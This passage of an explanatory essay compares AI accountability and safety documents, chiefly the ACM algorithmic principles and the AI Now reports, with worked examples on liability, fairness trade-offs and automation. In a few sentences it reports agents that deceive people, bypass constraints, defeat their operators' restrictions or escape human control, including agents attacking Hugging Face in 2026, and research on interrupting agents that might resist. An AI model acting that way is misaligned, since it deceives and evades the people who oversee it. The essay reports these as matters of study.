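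The council also asks policymakers, who can compel companies to act, to hold institutions that use algorithms to "the same standards" as institutions where people make the decisions. One advantage is that legislatures need not first write a special law on algorithms. But the standard can be low, because human loan officers may have been prejudiced too, and the harm grows when one faulty model replaces hundreds of officers with different faults.

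The council dropped many of the practical measures, including the Social Impact Statement, the published contact and the plan for the end of a system's life. It called for attention to the principles in every phase of development and use, but only "to the extent necessary to minimize potential harms while realizing the benefits". Simson Garfinkel, who co-chaired the working group with Matthews, wrote in American Scientist that the principles addressed many concerns about algorithms without limiting their beneficial uses. He compared them to the fair information practices that privacy regulators had developed over forty years.

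The statement also dropped fairness as a principle. A bank that tests its model, finds discriminatory harm and documents the result has met the seventh principle, even if it keeps using the model. The demand for equal standards partly fills this gap, because it holds a bank's software to the same rules against discrimination as its loan officers. But that demand depends on existing law, whose coverage Barocas and Selbst had doubted. Matthews explains that the council wanted to enable oversight rather than prescribe "specific ethics", since societies rank ethical values differently. Oversight lets others inspect a system and judge it by whatever standard they choose.

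At the September panel, Dan Rubins of Legal Robot, a start-up that analyses contracts, said his company was basing its transparency report on the principles. This is limited evidence that the principles were used, because it comes from one small company and Rubins was a guest at the council's own event.

### Answering for decisions that nobody can explain

The accountability principle is the boldest of the seven. It applies "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how an algorithm produces its results. The council thus separates the duty to explain a decision from the duty to take responsibility for it, which people easily confuse.

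The main argument for separating them is about incentives. Suppose a bank can choose between two models. The transparent one earns $2 million a year, and the people it wrongly refuses could claim $200,000. The opaque one earns $2.1 million, and the people it wrongly refuses could claim $500,000. If opacity excused the bank from paying, the bank would make $2.1 million with the opaque model and $1.8 million with the transparent one. Under the ACM's rule, it would make only $1.6 million with the opaque model, so it has a reason to choose the transparent one.

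Like FAT/ML's requirement to designate a responsible person, the ACM rule means the applicant doesn't have to find out who made the mistake. The ACM rule is harder to evade because it makes the whole institution responsible.

It is fair to hold an institution responsible for a system it could not understand, because the institution chose to use the system and benefits from it. The law already contains similar rules. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that an employer can be liable for what its employees do within the scope of their employment. This liability applies even though the employer cannot know what its employees are thinking. The law firm also interprets a California statute as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. ACM's council wrote about analytics, but its rule would work the same way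 for an AI agent that makes purchases or signs contracts.

It is hard to define what the institution must answer for. Under disparate impact, the doctrine that Barocas and Selbst had examined, a court can compare outcomes between groups without knowing how the algorithm works. But a claim of intentional discrimination depends on why the employer acted, and a claim of negligence depends on whether it took reasonable care. Both are hard to prove if nobody can explain the decision. The analogy with employees does not remove this problem, because an employer's liability normally depends on the employee having done something wrong, and the law has no settled test for wrongdoing by an algorithm. The council left others to decide whether institutions should be liable for every harmful error or only for errors that a careful institution would have avoided.

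The rule can also put the burden on the wrong party. A small employer that buys a hiring filter must answer for it, but the vendor has the description of the training data and may refuse to share it. A large bank could demand the description in its contract, but a shop with ten employees probably could not.

### Bias as the harm in view

The statement uses "bias" and its variants six times, and "discrimination" or "discriminatory" twice. It never mentions autonomy, physical safety or the loss of human control over a system, and never uses the terms "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". ACM's press release gave four examples of the problem: job sites that might show better-paid jobs to men, prejudicial data in credit scores, the selection of news on social media, and reports that might bias sentencing and parole decisions against African Americans.

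The council leaves physical accidents out of its examples without giving a reason, though nothing in the text excludes them. Its definition of an algorithm is broad enough to cover the software in a car or a cleaning robot. Its list of affected areas includes healthcare, where a wrong decision can injure a patient. The auditability principle applies whenever someone suspects harm of any kind.

The council also writes that even well-engineered systems can go wrong when the conditions of their use change and invalidate the original assumptions. This is close to two problems that safety researchers had studied, distributional shift and the case in which Russell and colleagues' assumption φ is false. Matthews cites a system for predicting earthquakes that others reused to predict crime. An earthquake forecast does not affect later earthquakes, but police officers sent to a neighbourhood because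 of a crime forecast will make more arrests there, and those arrests affect the next forecast. The seven principles include no specific remedy for such changes, although routine testing might reveal them.

The council's members knew about other dangers. The column in Communications of the ACM lists how self-driving cars should be required to act as a policy question, alongside questions about phone privacy and voting machines, before turning to algorithms that make decisions about people. It apparently treats the behaviour of autonomous vehicles as a separate subject. The council had committees for privacy, security and other areas, which may have made a narrow statement seem natural.

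### Nine principles in 2022

The 2017 list stayed in use for years. In 2018, ACM's European committee and a partner organisation added ten recommendations on automated decisions (ACM, 2018), and the US committee attached the seven principles to its comments on the national AI research plan (ACM, 2022). *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) replaced the list on 18 October 2022 with nine principles: legitimacy and competency, minimising harm, security and privacy, transparency, interpretability and explainability, maintainability, contestability and auditability, accountability and responsibility, and limiting environmental impacts.

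Legitimacy is the most important addition, because it concerns whether anyone should build the system at all. Designers need authorisation, expertise in the field and a scientific basis for the intended use, and the risks must be proportional to the problem. Baeza-Yates and Matthews conclude that nobody should deploy software that infers personality from pictures of faces, since it has no clear scientific basis. The 2017 principles would have let a company sell such software if it kept good records and tested for bias. Legitimacy also partly answers the objection of Greene and colleagues that ethics statements take the technology for granted.

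Other changes restored ideas from the FAT/ML text. Systems should report their confidence in each output, and people should intervene when that confidence is low. Developers should give outsiders access for testing and remove terms of service that discourage publishing the results. Trade secrets may still justify giving access only to qualified people, but they no longer excuse a company from outside scrutiny.

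The accountability rule changed little. Baeza-Yates and Matthews extend it from single algorithms to "entire systems as deployed" and leave legal liability to lawmakers. They also expect organisations that find a problem to document the conditions under which they would suspend or end the system's use.

Physical harm is now an explicit concern. Baeza-Yates and Matthews ask for independent verification of systems with a critical impact on life and well-being, and for more transparency where there is a "risk to human life". They also count reinforcement learning as AI. But discrimination remains central, and they still do not mention the possibility that a system might escape human control.

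### Agents in 2025

That possibility appeared three years later in a policy brief from ACM's European committee, *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025). The brief discusses systems that use language models to pursue goals with little human oversight. It warns that an agent with a poorly specified objective may take dangerous shortcuts, bypass constraints or deceive people, and that agents can "operate beyond meaningful human control". The warning about objectives is close to the reward hacking described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the warning about control goes further than anything that paper emphasised.

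Bellogín and colleagues still address the older concerns. They discuss bias, job losses, misinformation and emotional dependence on AI companions, and they want regulators to supervise systems continuously during use. Two of the seven authors, Gerhard Schimpf and Gürkan Solmaz, had commented on the 2022 principles, so the wider scope did not come entirely from newcomers. The brief comes from a European subcommittee, though, and does not amend the nine principles.

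In ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), Schimpf said that anyone who had predicted such systems fifteen years earlier would have seemed to be "dreaming up a science fiction novel". AAAI's panel had already sceptically discussed the loss of human control in 2009.

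## The first AI Now report (2016)

In September 2016, four months before the ACM statement, AI Now published a report on the near-term social and economic effects of AI. It summarises a symposium that New York University's Information Law Institute and the White House held on 7 July. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts attended a closed workshop during the day and then a public programme in the evening.

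The symposium had four themes: social inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. The organisers distributed primers on all four before the workshop, so the discussion began from their choice of subjects. The chairs were Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research Group, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016). Crawford told the audience that the themes were "the structural issues of the present". In her view, the central questions were who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they work, and who would face the risks.

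These questions can reveal a problem even when a system is accurate, does what its owner intended and treats social groups equally. Suppose a hospital buys software that matches nurses' shifts to the expected number of patients. The forecasts are good and the hospital keeps the money it saves, but nurses now learn their shifts a day ahead instead of a month ahead and can't arrange childcare.

### The four themes

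Under the theme of inequality, the report went beyond FAT/ML's subject of biased decisions to include unequal access to the technology. Few organisations had both the large amounts of data and the expensive computing needed to train an AI system. People outside those organisations mostly had to accept systems that others had designed.

Crawford soon wrote about biased decisions again, this time with Ryan Calo, the law scholar who had given feedback on the 2015 research priorities. Their article *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* in October 2016, cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate for white defendants.

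The best-documented contribution on labour came from Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. In his symposium speech, *Is This Time Different?* (Furman, 2016), he rejected the idea that machines would make most people unemployable. He worried instead that "this time could be the same" as recent decades, in which less educated workers had kept their jobs partly by accepting lower relative wages. In 1975, full-time workers with only a high school degree earned over 80 percent as much as those with at least a college degree. By 2014 they earned less than 60 percent.

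Furman's council combined wage data with an existing estimate of how likely each occupation was to be automated. He said that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure, compared with 31 percent of jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. The AI Now report repeated the 83 percent figure.

Furman's chart labels the 83 percent as a median probability of automation, which is different from a share of jobs. Suppose five low-paid occupations of equal size have probabilities of 10, 60, 83, 90 and 95 percent. The median is 83 percent, but the expected share of jobs lost is the average, about 68 percent. Furman also called the underlying estimate "highly uncertain". It implied that about half of all US jobs were at risk, while researchers at the OECD had put the share at 9 percent. His argument depends less on the level of risk than on the difference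 between low-wage and high-wage jobs, and the estimates would have to be badly wrong for that difference to disappear.

The 2015 priorities also covered lost jobs and wages. AI Now added the treatment of workers who, like the nurses above, keep their jobs but are now managed partly by software.

Crawford and Calo describe a healthcare program that learned the wrong lesson from accurate records. It predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia, and it worked well in most situations. But it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, so few of them appeared in the records as needing further care.

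Suppose, for example, that 30 percent of asthma patients would develop complications on an ordinary ward, but only 5 percent do in intensive care. If the rate for other patients is 10 percent, the program will rank asthma patients as safer. More records from the same hospital would only reinforce that ranking. The prediction is correct as long as the hospital keeps sending asthma patients to intensive care, but becomes false once doctors act on it by treating them on an ordinary ward. Russell and colleagues had described this kind of failure in general terms, as a system that meets its requirement while an assumption about its environment is false.

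The last theme, ethical responsibility, included the duties of professionals who build AI or rely on it. A doctor who sends an asthma patient home on the program's advice has a code of ethics, but it probably doesn't cover when to trust a program, and the programmer may not have a binding code of ethics.

### The recommendations

AI Now phrased most of its recommendations as instructions without saying who should carry them out, though the content usually makes this fairly clear.

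| Recommendation | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Give more people access to the data, computing and training needed to develop AI, especially groups that lack them | Companies, universities and governments |
| Update standards of fair labour for workplaces that software manages, and investigate other ways of distributing income | Legislators and labour regulators |
| Develop ways to measure accuracy, fairness and harm, to notify people of automated decisions, and to correct mistakes | Researchers and their funders |
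| Clarify that two US laws on computer crime and copyright do not restrict research into AI accountability | The US government |
| Develop methods for assessing the effects of AI in actual use, and build them into regulation and enforcement | Researchers and government agencies |
| Design systems together with the communities they affect | Developers and the organisations that use their systems |
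| Increase diversity among AI developers and researchers, and combine technical with social research | Employers, universities and the AI field |
| Update codes of ethics, and teach ethics and civil rights to computer science students | Professional societies, including AAAI and ACM, and universities |

The recommendation on notifying people fills a gap in the FAT/ML principles. Those principles give a rejected job applicant someone to contact, but she has no reason to contact them if she does not know that software rejected her.

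Furman opposed replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, an idea that the recommendation on income might suggest. Existing US programmes go mainly to poorer households, so spreading the same money over everyone would leave those households with less. For example, if a government divides $10,000 among the poorest five of ten households, each gets $2,000. Dividing it among all ten would give each $1,000, and keeping the poorest at $2,000 would take twice the budget. This is a good argument against replacing benefits at the same cost, but it doesn't apply to a basic income added to existing programmes, which would need much more tax revenue.

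The recommendation on diversity concerns who is present when a team decides what to build and test. A developer whom police have never stopped without cause may not think to ask how arrest records came about. Hiring a more diverse group of developers makes it more likely that someone will ask, but does not give that person the authority to delay a product. Involving affected communities has the same weakness unless they can reject a design.

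### Permission to examine closed systems

The recommendation on computer crime law responded to a current dispute. On 29 June 2016, eight days before the symposium, the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of a group of professors and journalists who wanted to find out whether online algorithms discriminated in areas such as employment and housing, but feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (press release, ACLU 2016). The ACLU said a section of the law made it a crime to violate a website's terms of service, which the site's owner could write and change at will.

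The problem affects audits with simulated users, one of the accountability researchers' main methods. Tschantz and Datta used this method to audit Google's advertising. An auditor who creates false accounts on a site that forbids them breaks its terms, even if nobody is harmed. The site's owner could in effect use criminal law to prevent an outside audit.

The FAT/ML group had tried to solve this problem by asking companies to permit audits in their terms of service. But a company that expects embarrassing results has the most reason to refuse. AI Now wanted the government to remove the legal threat instead, which would protect audits of unwilling companies too. But spammers and fraudsters also create false accounts, so officials would need a way to tell them from researchers. Companies could also still detect the researchers' accounts and close them.

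In 2020 a federal district court ruled that merely breaking a site's terms was not a crime under the Act, and dismissed the lawsuit. The ruling gave the researchers much of what they had wanted, but it did not affect the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking the technical locks on software and had also concerned AI Now.

### The near-term horizon

According to NYU Law, the symposium focused on the crucial decisions of the next five to ten years. It used this horizon mainly because institutions were already buying AI systems. Once a court or hospital has reorganised its work around a system, removing it becomes expensive, so the best time to raise objections is before then. Crawford and Calo make this argument when they call for ensuring that changes are beneficial "before they are built further into the infrastructure of everyday life".

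Another reason for leaving out safety and control was the setting. The symposium belonged to a White House series on the near-term impact of AI, and an earlier workshop in Pittsburgh had covered those subjects, so the New York organisers could omit them without implying that nobody should study them.

The report's themes do not include superintelligence, accidents or human control over AI, and no recommendation is specifically about them. The recommendation on measuring errors and harms in use could cover an accident, such as a medical robot injuring a patient. It would help people notice the injury and obtain redress, but it includes no guidance on how to design a robot that avoids such injuries.

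"Near-term" can mean within a set number of years or limited to the kinds of system that already exist. July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, was ten years after the symposium. By date, agents that defeat their operators' restrictions therefore fell almost exactly at the end of the period, but studying only the systems in use in 2016 would have taught researchers little about them. Focusing on existing systems gives researchers better evidence, but they risk missing new kinds of system that arrive within the same decade.

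### "There is a blind spot in AI research"

Crawford and Calo published their article the same week that the White House released its report on the future of AI. They had helped to organise the workshops behind that report. They complain that hospitals and courts already use autonomous systems, yet there are "no agreed methods" for assessing the lasting effects on people.

Crawford and Calo describe three responses to concerns about AI, which they consider valuable but insufficient. Companies comply with laws and industry standards, often only after a scandal. Designers consult likely users and try to build their values into a product, but usually assume that the product will be built. Greene and colleagues made the same objection to ethics statements three years later. The third response is the thought experiment, such as a machine that takes over the world or a driverless car that must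 choose whom to hit. Crawford and Calo argue that policymakers learn little from the car example about whether to invest in public transport instead, or how safe a driverless car should be before it is allowed on the roads.

Crawford and Calo propose a fourth response, "social-systems analysis", which would examine a system's effects from conception to regulation and draw on law, sociology, anthropology and other disciplines. Their main example is Chicago's use of algorithms to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that this made some people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime. They would also study the history of the police data, ask residents about it, and check whether the police use similar techniques to identify officers likely to commit misconduct.

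The last question would never come up in a test of accuracy. A perfectly accurate program could still be unfair if the police applied it only to residents. But established disciplines found the faults in both of the article's most detailed examples. Criminologists evaluated the Chicago program, and computer scientists discovered the pneumonia program's mistake. Social-systems analysis would go further and explain why these faults arose and who should have prevented them. It is also hard to know when such an analysis is complete, because it is supposed to consider "all the possible effects of AI systems on all parties", whereas Amodei and colleagues had given their readers much smaller tasks.

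The article's opening summary goes further than its argument by claiming that fears about the future are "distracting researchers" from the risks of deployed systems. Crawford and Calo do say that hypothetical situations have dominated public debate, but they offer no evidence that this led researchers to neglect deployed systems. They also observe that many researchers who reject the idea of a technological singularity support the introduction of relatively untested systems, and fear of superintelligent machines can hardly be distracting those researchers.

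They also leave little room for technical safety research. They do not cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published four months earlier, and it fits none of the three responses well. They count Google's proposed "red button" for stopping an AI system as compliance, but the paper they cite for it, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is technical research that no law required. It studies how people can interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to resist.

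### Present harm and future systems

A safety researcher could accept nearly everything in the article about deployed systems and still reject the claim that safety research distracts from their problems. Someone who studies reinforcement learning would not necessarily interview Chicago residents if they stopped, and the two kinds of work need different training. Some results are also useful for both, such as a method for detecting that a model has learned a misleading pattern from its data, which would help with the pneumonia program and with a more capable system later.

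Crawford and Calo want analysis to begin when a system is conceived, because problems are harder to correct after deployment. By the same reasoning, researchers should study how to control capable agents before companies sell them. Waiting until the agents have harmed someone would repeat the mistake that Crawford and Calo found in hospitals and courts.

The White House took a similar view that same week. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, records that a government committee judged that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. The committee wanted the government to deal with risks already visible while investing in research on longer-term ones.

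The two kinds of research do compete for some resources, however. A newspaper has one front page, a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings, and a foundation that funds both has to divide its budget. Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in social-systems analysis. That request does not depend on the claim of distraction, since a funder could agree that social-systems analysis gets too little money without thinking that safety research gets too much. But the funder still has to decide where the next grant would do more good, and the article's examples of present harm are not enough to decide that without some estimate of what each kind of research would prevent.

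## The second AI Now report (2017)

AI Now published its second report on 18 October 2017, thirteen months after the first. Alex Campolo, Madelyn Sanfilippo, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford wrote it, and Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas edited it. Selbst and Barocas had written "Big Data's Disparate Impact" together, and Barocas was also one of the thirteen people who wrote the FAT/ML principles. The 2016 report had summarised a symposium, whereas the 2017 report reviewed the past year's research and presented the recommendations as the institute's own.

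The Obama White House helped run the 2016 symposium. AI Now held the next one at the MIT Media Lab, after Donald Trump became president. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017) lists three themes: research on bias, the law of basic rights, and how AI policy would develop under Trump.

The report covers four areas: labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. Rights and liberties is a new theme, and healthcare is no longer a separate one. Campolo and colleagues mention medical data and medical ethics in other chapters, but when they explain their choice of areas they give no reason for dropping healthcare.

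### Labour and automation

In their chapter on labour, Campolo and colleagues take the prospect of mass job losses seriously. They cite an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that robots cost the United States between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs from 1990 to 2007. But they find research on particular industries and tasks more useful. From this research, the chapter reports a McKinsey estimate that machines could take over about a third of the activities in 60 percent of occupations, which the executive summary overstates as a third of tasks for "the majority of workers". Some occupations employ far more people than others, so 60 percent of occupations may not employ most workers.

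The *AI Now 2017 Report* argues that researchers have neglected workers who keep their jobs but are managed by software. Uber's drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride and could not see the destination, so they could not avoid short, unprofitable trips. Uber also drew on research showing that taxi drivers tend to set an earnings target and stop when they reach it. When it wanted more cars on the road, it sent drivers messages telling them they were close to a target. Drivers learned from *The New York Times* that they had been part of an experiment.

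Employers have always used incentives, but the AI Now 2017 Report argues that a company with enough data can now find out which ones work on each individual. The report also describes software from a firm called Veriato, which records almost everything employees do on a computer and can warn those whose behaviour is unusual. The software also rates the tone of their emails, and the firm interprets negative language as a sign that someone may be about to leave. This is good evidence of surveillance but weaker evidence of harm, since each employer decides what to do with the results. The report calls for workers to have a say in whether and how employers monitor them.

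### Bias and the formulas for fairness

In statistics, a sample is biased if some people were more likely to enter it than others. In law and ordinary speech, "bias" means prejudice. Campolo and colleagues use this wider meaning because statistical faults often lead to unequal treatment. Medical AI, for example, often learns from data from clinical trials, which have historically enrolled mostly white men, even for conditions that mainly affect other people.

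Some bias is profitable. For example, a lender that predicts risk more precisely can refuse more people in precarious circumstances and earn more from the rest. Better data would not give this lender a reason to stop, so the AI Now 2017 Report calls for new incentives as well as new tests.

The second AI Now report also connects bias with who builds the systems. In the United States, women were about 18 percent of computer science graduates but only 11 percent of computer engineers. These figures do not measure how much the make-up of the workforce affects the products.

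On technical definitions of fairness, the authors are cautious but not hostile. They describe attempts to write social norms into the training of AI systems as "hopeful developments", but add that none of the methods "cleanly solve the problem of bias". One reason comes from the criminologist Richard Berk and his colleagues, who argue that trade-offs between fairness and accuracy are unavoidable when groups differ in their base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, such as reoffending. Here is an invented example, in which a court's software flags defendants as likely to reoffend:

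| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 30% | 30% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the software misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged. The court could equalise the last row by flagging 240 of the 800 non-reoffenders in group B, but then only 37 percent of the flags in that group would be correct. As with the bank's loans and the hiring filter, someone still has to choose, though formal work on fairness revealed the conflict. The AI Now 2017 Report criticises people who expect a one-time technical "fix" and calls for researchers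 to study the history of bias in each field alongside the mathematics.

### Rights and the power of the state

The chapter on rights begins with the Book of Life, a register that classified South Africa's population by race. IBM helped the apartheid government build it from 1967 to 1983, and the government used it to move people it classed as non-white into segregated neighbourhoods. The register had constant technical problems, and officials eventually gave it up. Checking it for errors or fixing its faults would not have made it acceptable. Campolo and colleagues cite the historians Paul Edwards and Gabrielle Hecht, who argue that it still "worked" politically because it made racial identity a part of government.

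The report's main modern example is a platform that Palantir built for US immigration officers. It combines records of a person's schooling, family, phone calls, employment and addresses, previously held in separate databases. A government that builds such a system cannot choose who will use it next. The Obama administration bought this one in 2014, but it was due to begin operating in late 2017, under Trump.

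The 2017 AI Now report also discusses weapons, citing Heather Roff, who had commented on the 2015 research priorities. She argues that commanders may not know how a weapon that learns will respond in battle. This is the closest the chapter comes to the safety researchers' worry about control.

On privacy, the report in effect disagrees with the FAT/ML group, which had left the subject out because others covered it well. Privacy law mostly regulates the collection of data, but AI can infer facts that nobody collected, such as drug abuse from a person's Facebook posts. The person agreed to share only the posts, not the inference. The report concludes that twentieth-century models of privacy were not designed for such inferences.

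### Voluntary codes of ethics

Several organisations had recently written codes or principles for AI, including the engineering society IEEE, the Future of Life Institute and ACM. Campolo and colleagues call these "positive steps" with "real limitations". The codes depend on companies adopting them voluntarily, and nobody tracks whether companies follow them. No one has found a way to connect following a code with a system's actual effects either. A company could therefore adopt a code mainly as marketing. Campolo and colleagues also object that current approaches to AI ethics put too much responsibility on individual users and developers, who may have little power over what a company sells.

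The same objections apply to the FAT/ML principles, and to AI Now's own recommendations, which a research institute can't compel anyone to follow.

### The ten recommendations

1. Core public agencies should stop using "black box" AI and algorithmic systems.
2. Before releasing an AI system, companies should run rigorous trials to make sure that it will not amplify biases and errors. They should publish their methods, assumptions and results, and update them for each version.
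3. After release, companies should keep monitoring the system in different settings and communities, using open and rigorous methods. Where the stakes are high, the experiences of marginalised communities should have priority.
4. Researchers and policymakers should pay more attention to AI in hiring and in the management and monitoring of workers, including its effects on labour rights and its power to manipulate behaviour.
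5. There should be standards for tracking the origin, development and use of training data throughout its life. Researchers should also keep examining existing datasets for blind spots.
6. Research on bias should go beyond a narrowly technical approach and draw on expertise in each field, such as education or criminal justice.
7. There should be strong standards for auditing AI systems in actual use. The process of writing them should be accountable to the public, and there should be periodic revisions.
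8. Companies, universities and conferences should publish data on how many women, minorities and other marginalised people take part in AI research and development. The field should also examine its workplace cultures, because hiring alone is not enough.
9. The AI industry should hire experts from outside computer science and engineering, and give them the power to make decisions.
10. Codes of ethics should come with strong oversight, and companies should connect them to everyday development, promotions and product releases.

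Most of the 2016 recommendations did not specify who should act. Five of the ten 2017 recommendations (the first three, the eighth and the ninth) name the kind of institution responsible, and the first three are much closer to demands than to advice. The ninth also includes decision-making power, which was missing from the 2016 recommendation on diversity.

### "Black box" systems in public agencies

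The first recommendation covers "high stakes" agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education. Campolo and colleagues are concerned with whether anyone has checked a system, although "black box" usually means a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. They include the "unreviewed or unvalidated use" of pre-trained models, systems licensed from vendors, and processes that an agency creates itself. A simple points formula that a welfare office wrote and never tested would therefore be a black box, while a complex neural network that outsiders had examined thoroughly might not be.

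The wording is slightly ambiguous, but "unreviewed or unvalidated" almost certainly applies to licensed and in-house systems as well as pre-trained models. If it applied only to the pre-trained models, agencies would have to give up every system they had licensed or written. But the report recommends that, at a minimum, the systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review, and subject to accountability standards.

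The AI Now Institute (2017) was stricter about timing but looser about these conditions in its announcement of the report. It wanted agencies to stop "immediately" and move to systems that provide accountability through "validation, auditing, or public review". Because of the "or", a court whose vendor had validated its software in private could claim to satisfy the announcement, even though a defendant could not examine the software.

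The AI Now 2017 Report singles out public agencies because of due process, the right to a fair procedure when the state takes away someone's liberty or property. A defendant cannot effectively challenge a risk score without knowing how the software produced it. The report cites the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who found that courts were accepting trade secrecy as a reason to limit defendants' rights at trial. The US constitution imposes due process on governments, which may be why private companies face only the milder demands for trials and monitoring.

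ACM's more permissive rule from January would let a court use software that nobody could explain, as long as the court answered for the results. AI Now wanted the checks done before any further use. ACM's approach may be enough for a bank loan, because money can make up for most of the loss, but it is much less adequate for someone who has spent a year in jail because of a faulty score.

But stopping can also do harm. In the announcement, Whittaker wanted institutions to stop using black-box algorithms "until we have methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness", and the institute admitted that standard methods of testing did not yet exist. Taken literally, this is a suspension with no end date, during which officials would decide without the software and might decide worse. Campolo and colleagues themselves cite a study by Jon Kleinberg and others, which found that an algorithm could help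 judges jail fewer people before trial by predicting future crimes more accurately. If a county suspended a tool that safely kept 200 people a year out of jail, 200 more people would be jailed each year.

AI Now could reply that a county with an unreviewed tool cannot know whether the tool is of this kind. Finding out is also difficult, because only defendants whom judges release can reoffend, so nobody learns how many of the jailed defendants would have. This is a good reason to require a review before an agency adopts a new system. For systems already in use, it supports a review with a deadline at least as well as an indefinite halt.

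### Near-term and long-term risk

In the announcement, Whittaker complained of "a tendency to focus on the distant future" in discussions of AI's risks. None of the report's four areas or ten recommendations is about superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI. Campolo and colleagues come closest to stating an exclusion when they distinguish machine ethics, which concerns the ethics of intelligent machines themselves, from AI ethics, which concerns the social effects of AI and the choices of its designers and users. They write that they are "mostly concerned with the latter".

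AI Now also considered safety in a more ordinary sense. The report's second recommendation covers errors that result from training data, algorithms or "other elements of system design", and a trial before release could reveal some of the failures that Amodei and colleagues had described. In the announcement, the AI Now Institute also listed "safety and critical infrastructure" among its four research areas, in place of the report's ethics and governance.

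### From fairness to justice in 2018

The institute's next report, *AI Now Report 2018*, was more sceptical of both formulas and codes, and includes sections titled "Why Ethics is Not Enough" and "From Fairness to Justice". Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) write that fairness formulas "will almost inevitably miss key factors" unless researchers take account of social and political history, and that these formulas can hide deeper problems. They also cite studies finding that ethical commitments have little measurable effect on software development unless companies tie them to accountability and workplace practices.

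One of the report's cases shows why equal treatment can be too weak a goal. US immigration officials had changed their risk assessment software so that it recommended detention for every immigrant in custody. A parity test would not reveal that the software had stopped assessing risk, because the rate of detention recommendations would be 100 percent for every group.

The recommendations changed accordingly. In 2017 the institute wanted agencies to open their systems to review, but a vendor could still refuse to cooperate. Whittaker and colleagues propose that vendors waive trade secrecy before a public agency signs a contract. They want communities to have the right to reject facial recognition altogether, which goes beyond testing it for bias. They also call for protection for employees who expose wrongdoing or refuse to work on a project, and for more funding for lawsuits and labour organising.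 They say audits should cover a system's whole supply chain, including the energy it uses and the low-paid workers who label its data. Roel Dobbe, one of the ten authors, later made a similar point with Raji about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Whittaker and colleagues also oppose leaving regulation to a national AI safety body, because it would lack expertise in fields such as health and welfare. They would rather give more power to the agencies that already regulate each field, and they cite the US regulators of aviation and road safety as models. This approach suits software with one main use, such as a program that reads X-rays, but is less suitable for a general-purpose system that hospitals, banks and schools all use. A fault in the underlying model could affect all three, while each regulator examined only the system's use in its own field.

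## What the six documents included, set aside and left unmentioned

The authors of the six documents all wrote about harm from computer systems, and they published within 33 months of each other. Yet no single problem appears as a subject in all six. The table compares the documents on twelve problems, with three marks:

- "Treated" means that the authors make the problem a subject in its own right, as an entry, principle, theme, headed section or recommendation, or single it out in their summary.
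- "Set aside" means that they name the problem and say they will leave it to others or do without it.
- A dash means that they do neither. Either they never mention the problem, or they mention it only while discussing something else.

The open letter and its attached priorities count as one document. "Labour" covers both lost jobs and the treatment of workers. "Misuse" is the deliberate use of a working system against people. A "specification error" is a requirement or objective that doesn't match what the designer wanted. "Redress" is a way for affected people to challenge a decision and have it corrected.

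| Problem | Open letter and priorities (2015) | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | FAT/ML (2016) | AI Now (2016) | ACM (2017) | AI Now (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by algorithms | — | Set aside | Treated | Treated | Treated | Treated |
| Privacy | Treated | Set aside | Set aside | — | — | Treated |
| Labour | Treated | Set aside | — | Treated | — | Treated |
| Security | Treated | Set aside | — | — | — | — |
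| Misuse | — | Set aside | — | — | — | Treated |
| Weapons | Treated | — | — | — | — | Treated |
| Specification errors | Treated | Treated | — | — | — | — |
| Loss of control | Treated | Set aside | — | — | — | — |
| Explanation of decisions | — | Set aside | Treated | — | Treated | Treated |
| Redress | — | — | Treated | Treated | Treated | Treated |
| Audit | — | — | Treated | Treated | Treated | Treated |
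| Whether to build or use a system at all | — | — | — | — | — | Treated |

All four accountability documents discuss discrimination, redress and audit, which neither safety document covers. Specification errors appear only in the two safety documents. The two fields overlap on privacy, labour and weapons, mainly in their broadest documents, the 2015 priorities and the second AI Now report. Economists and lawyers contributed to both. The overlap is therefore in economics and law, and hardly extends to the technical problems that each field regarded as its own.

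The number of "Treated" entries in a column depends on which rows the table has, so the columns are not scores. *Concrete Problems* has only one "Treated" because the table puts side effects and reward hacking in the same row and has no rows for oversight, exploration or distributional shift. With those three rows added, it would have four out of fifteen.

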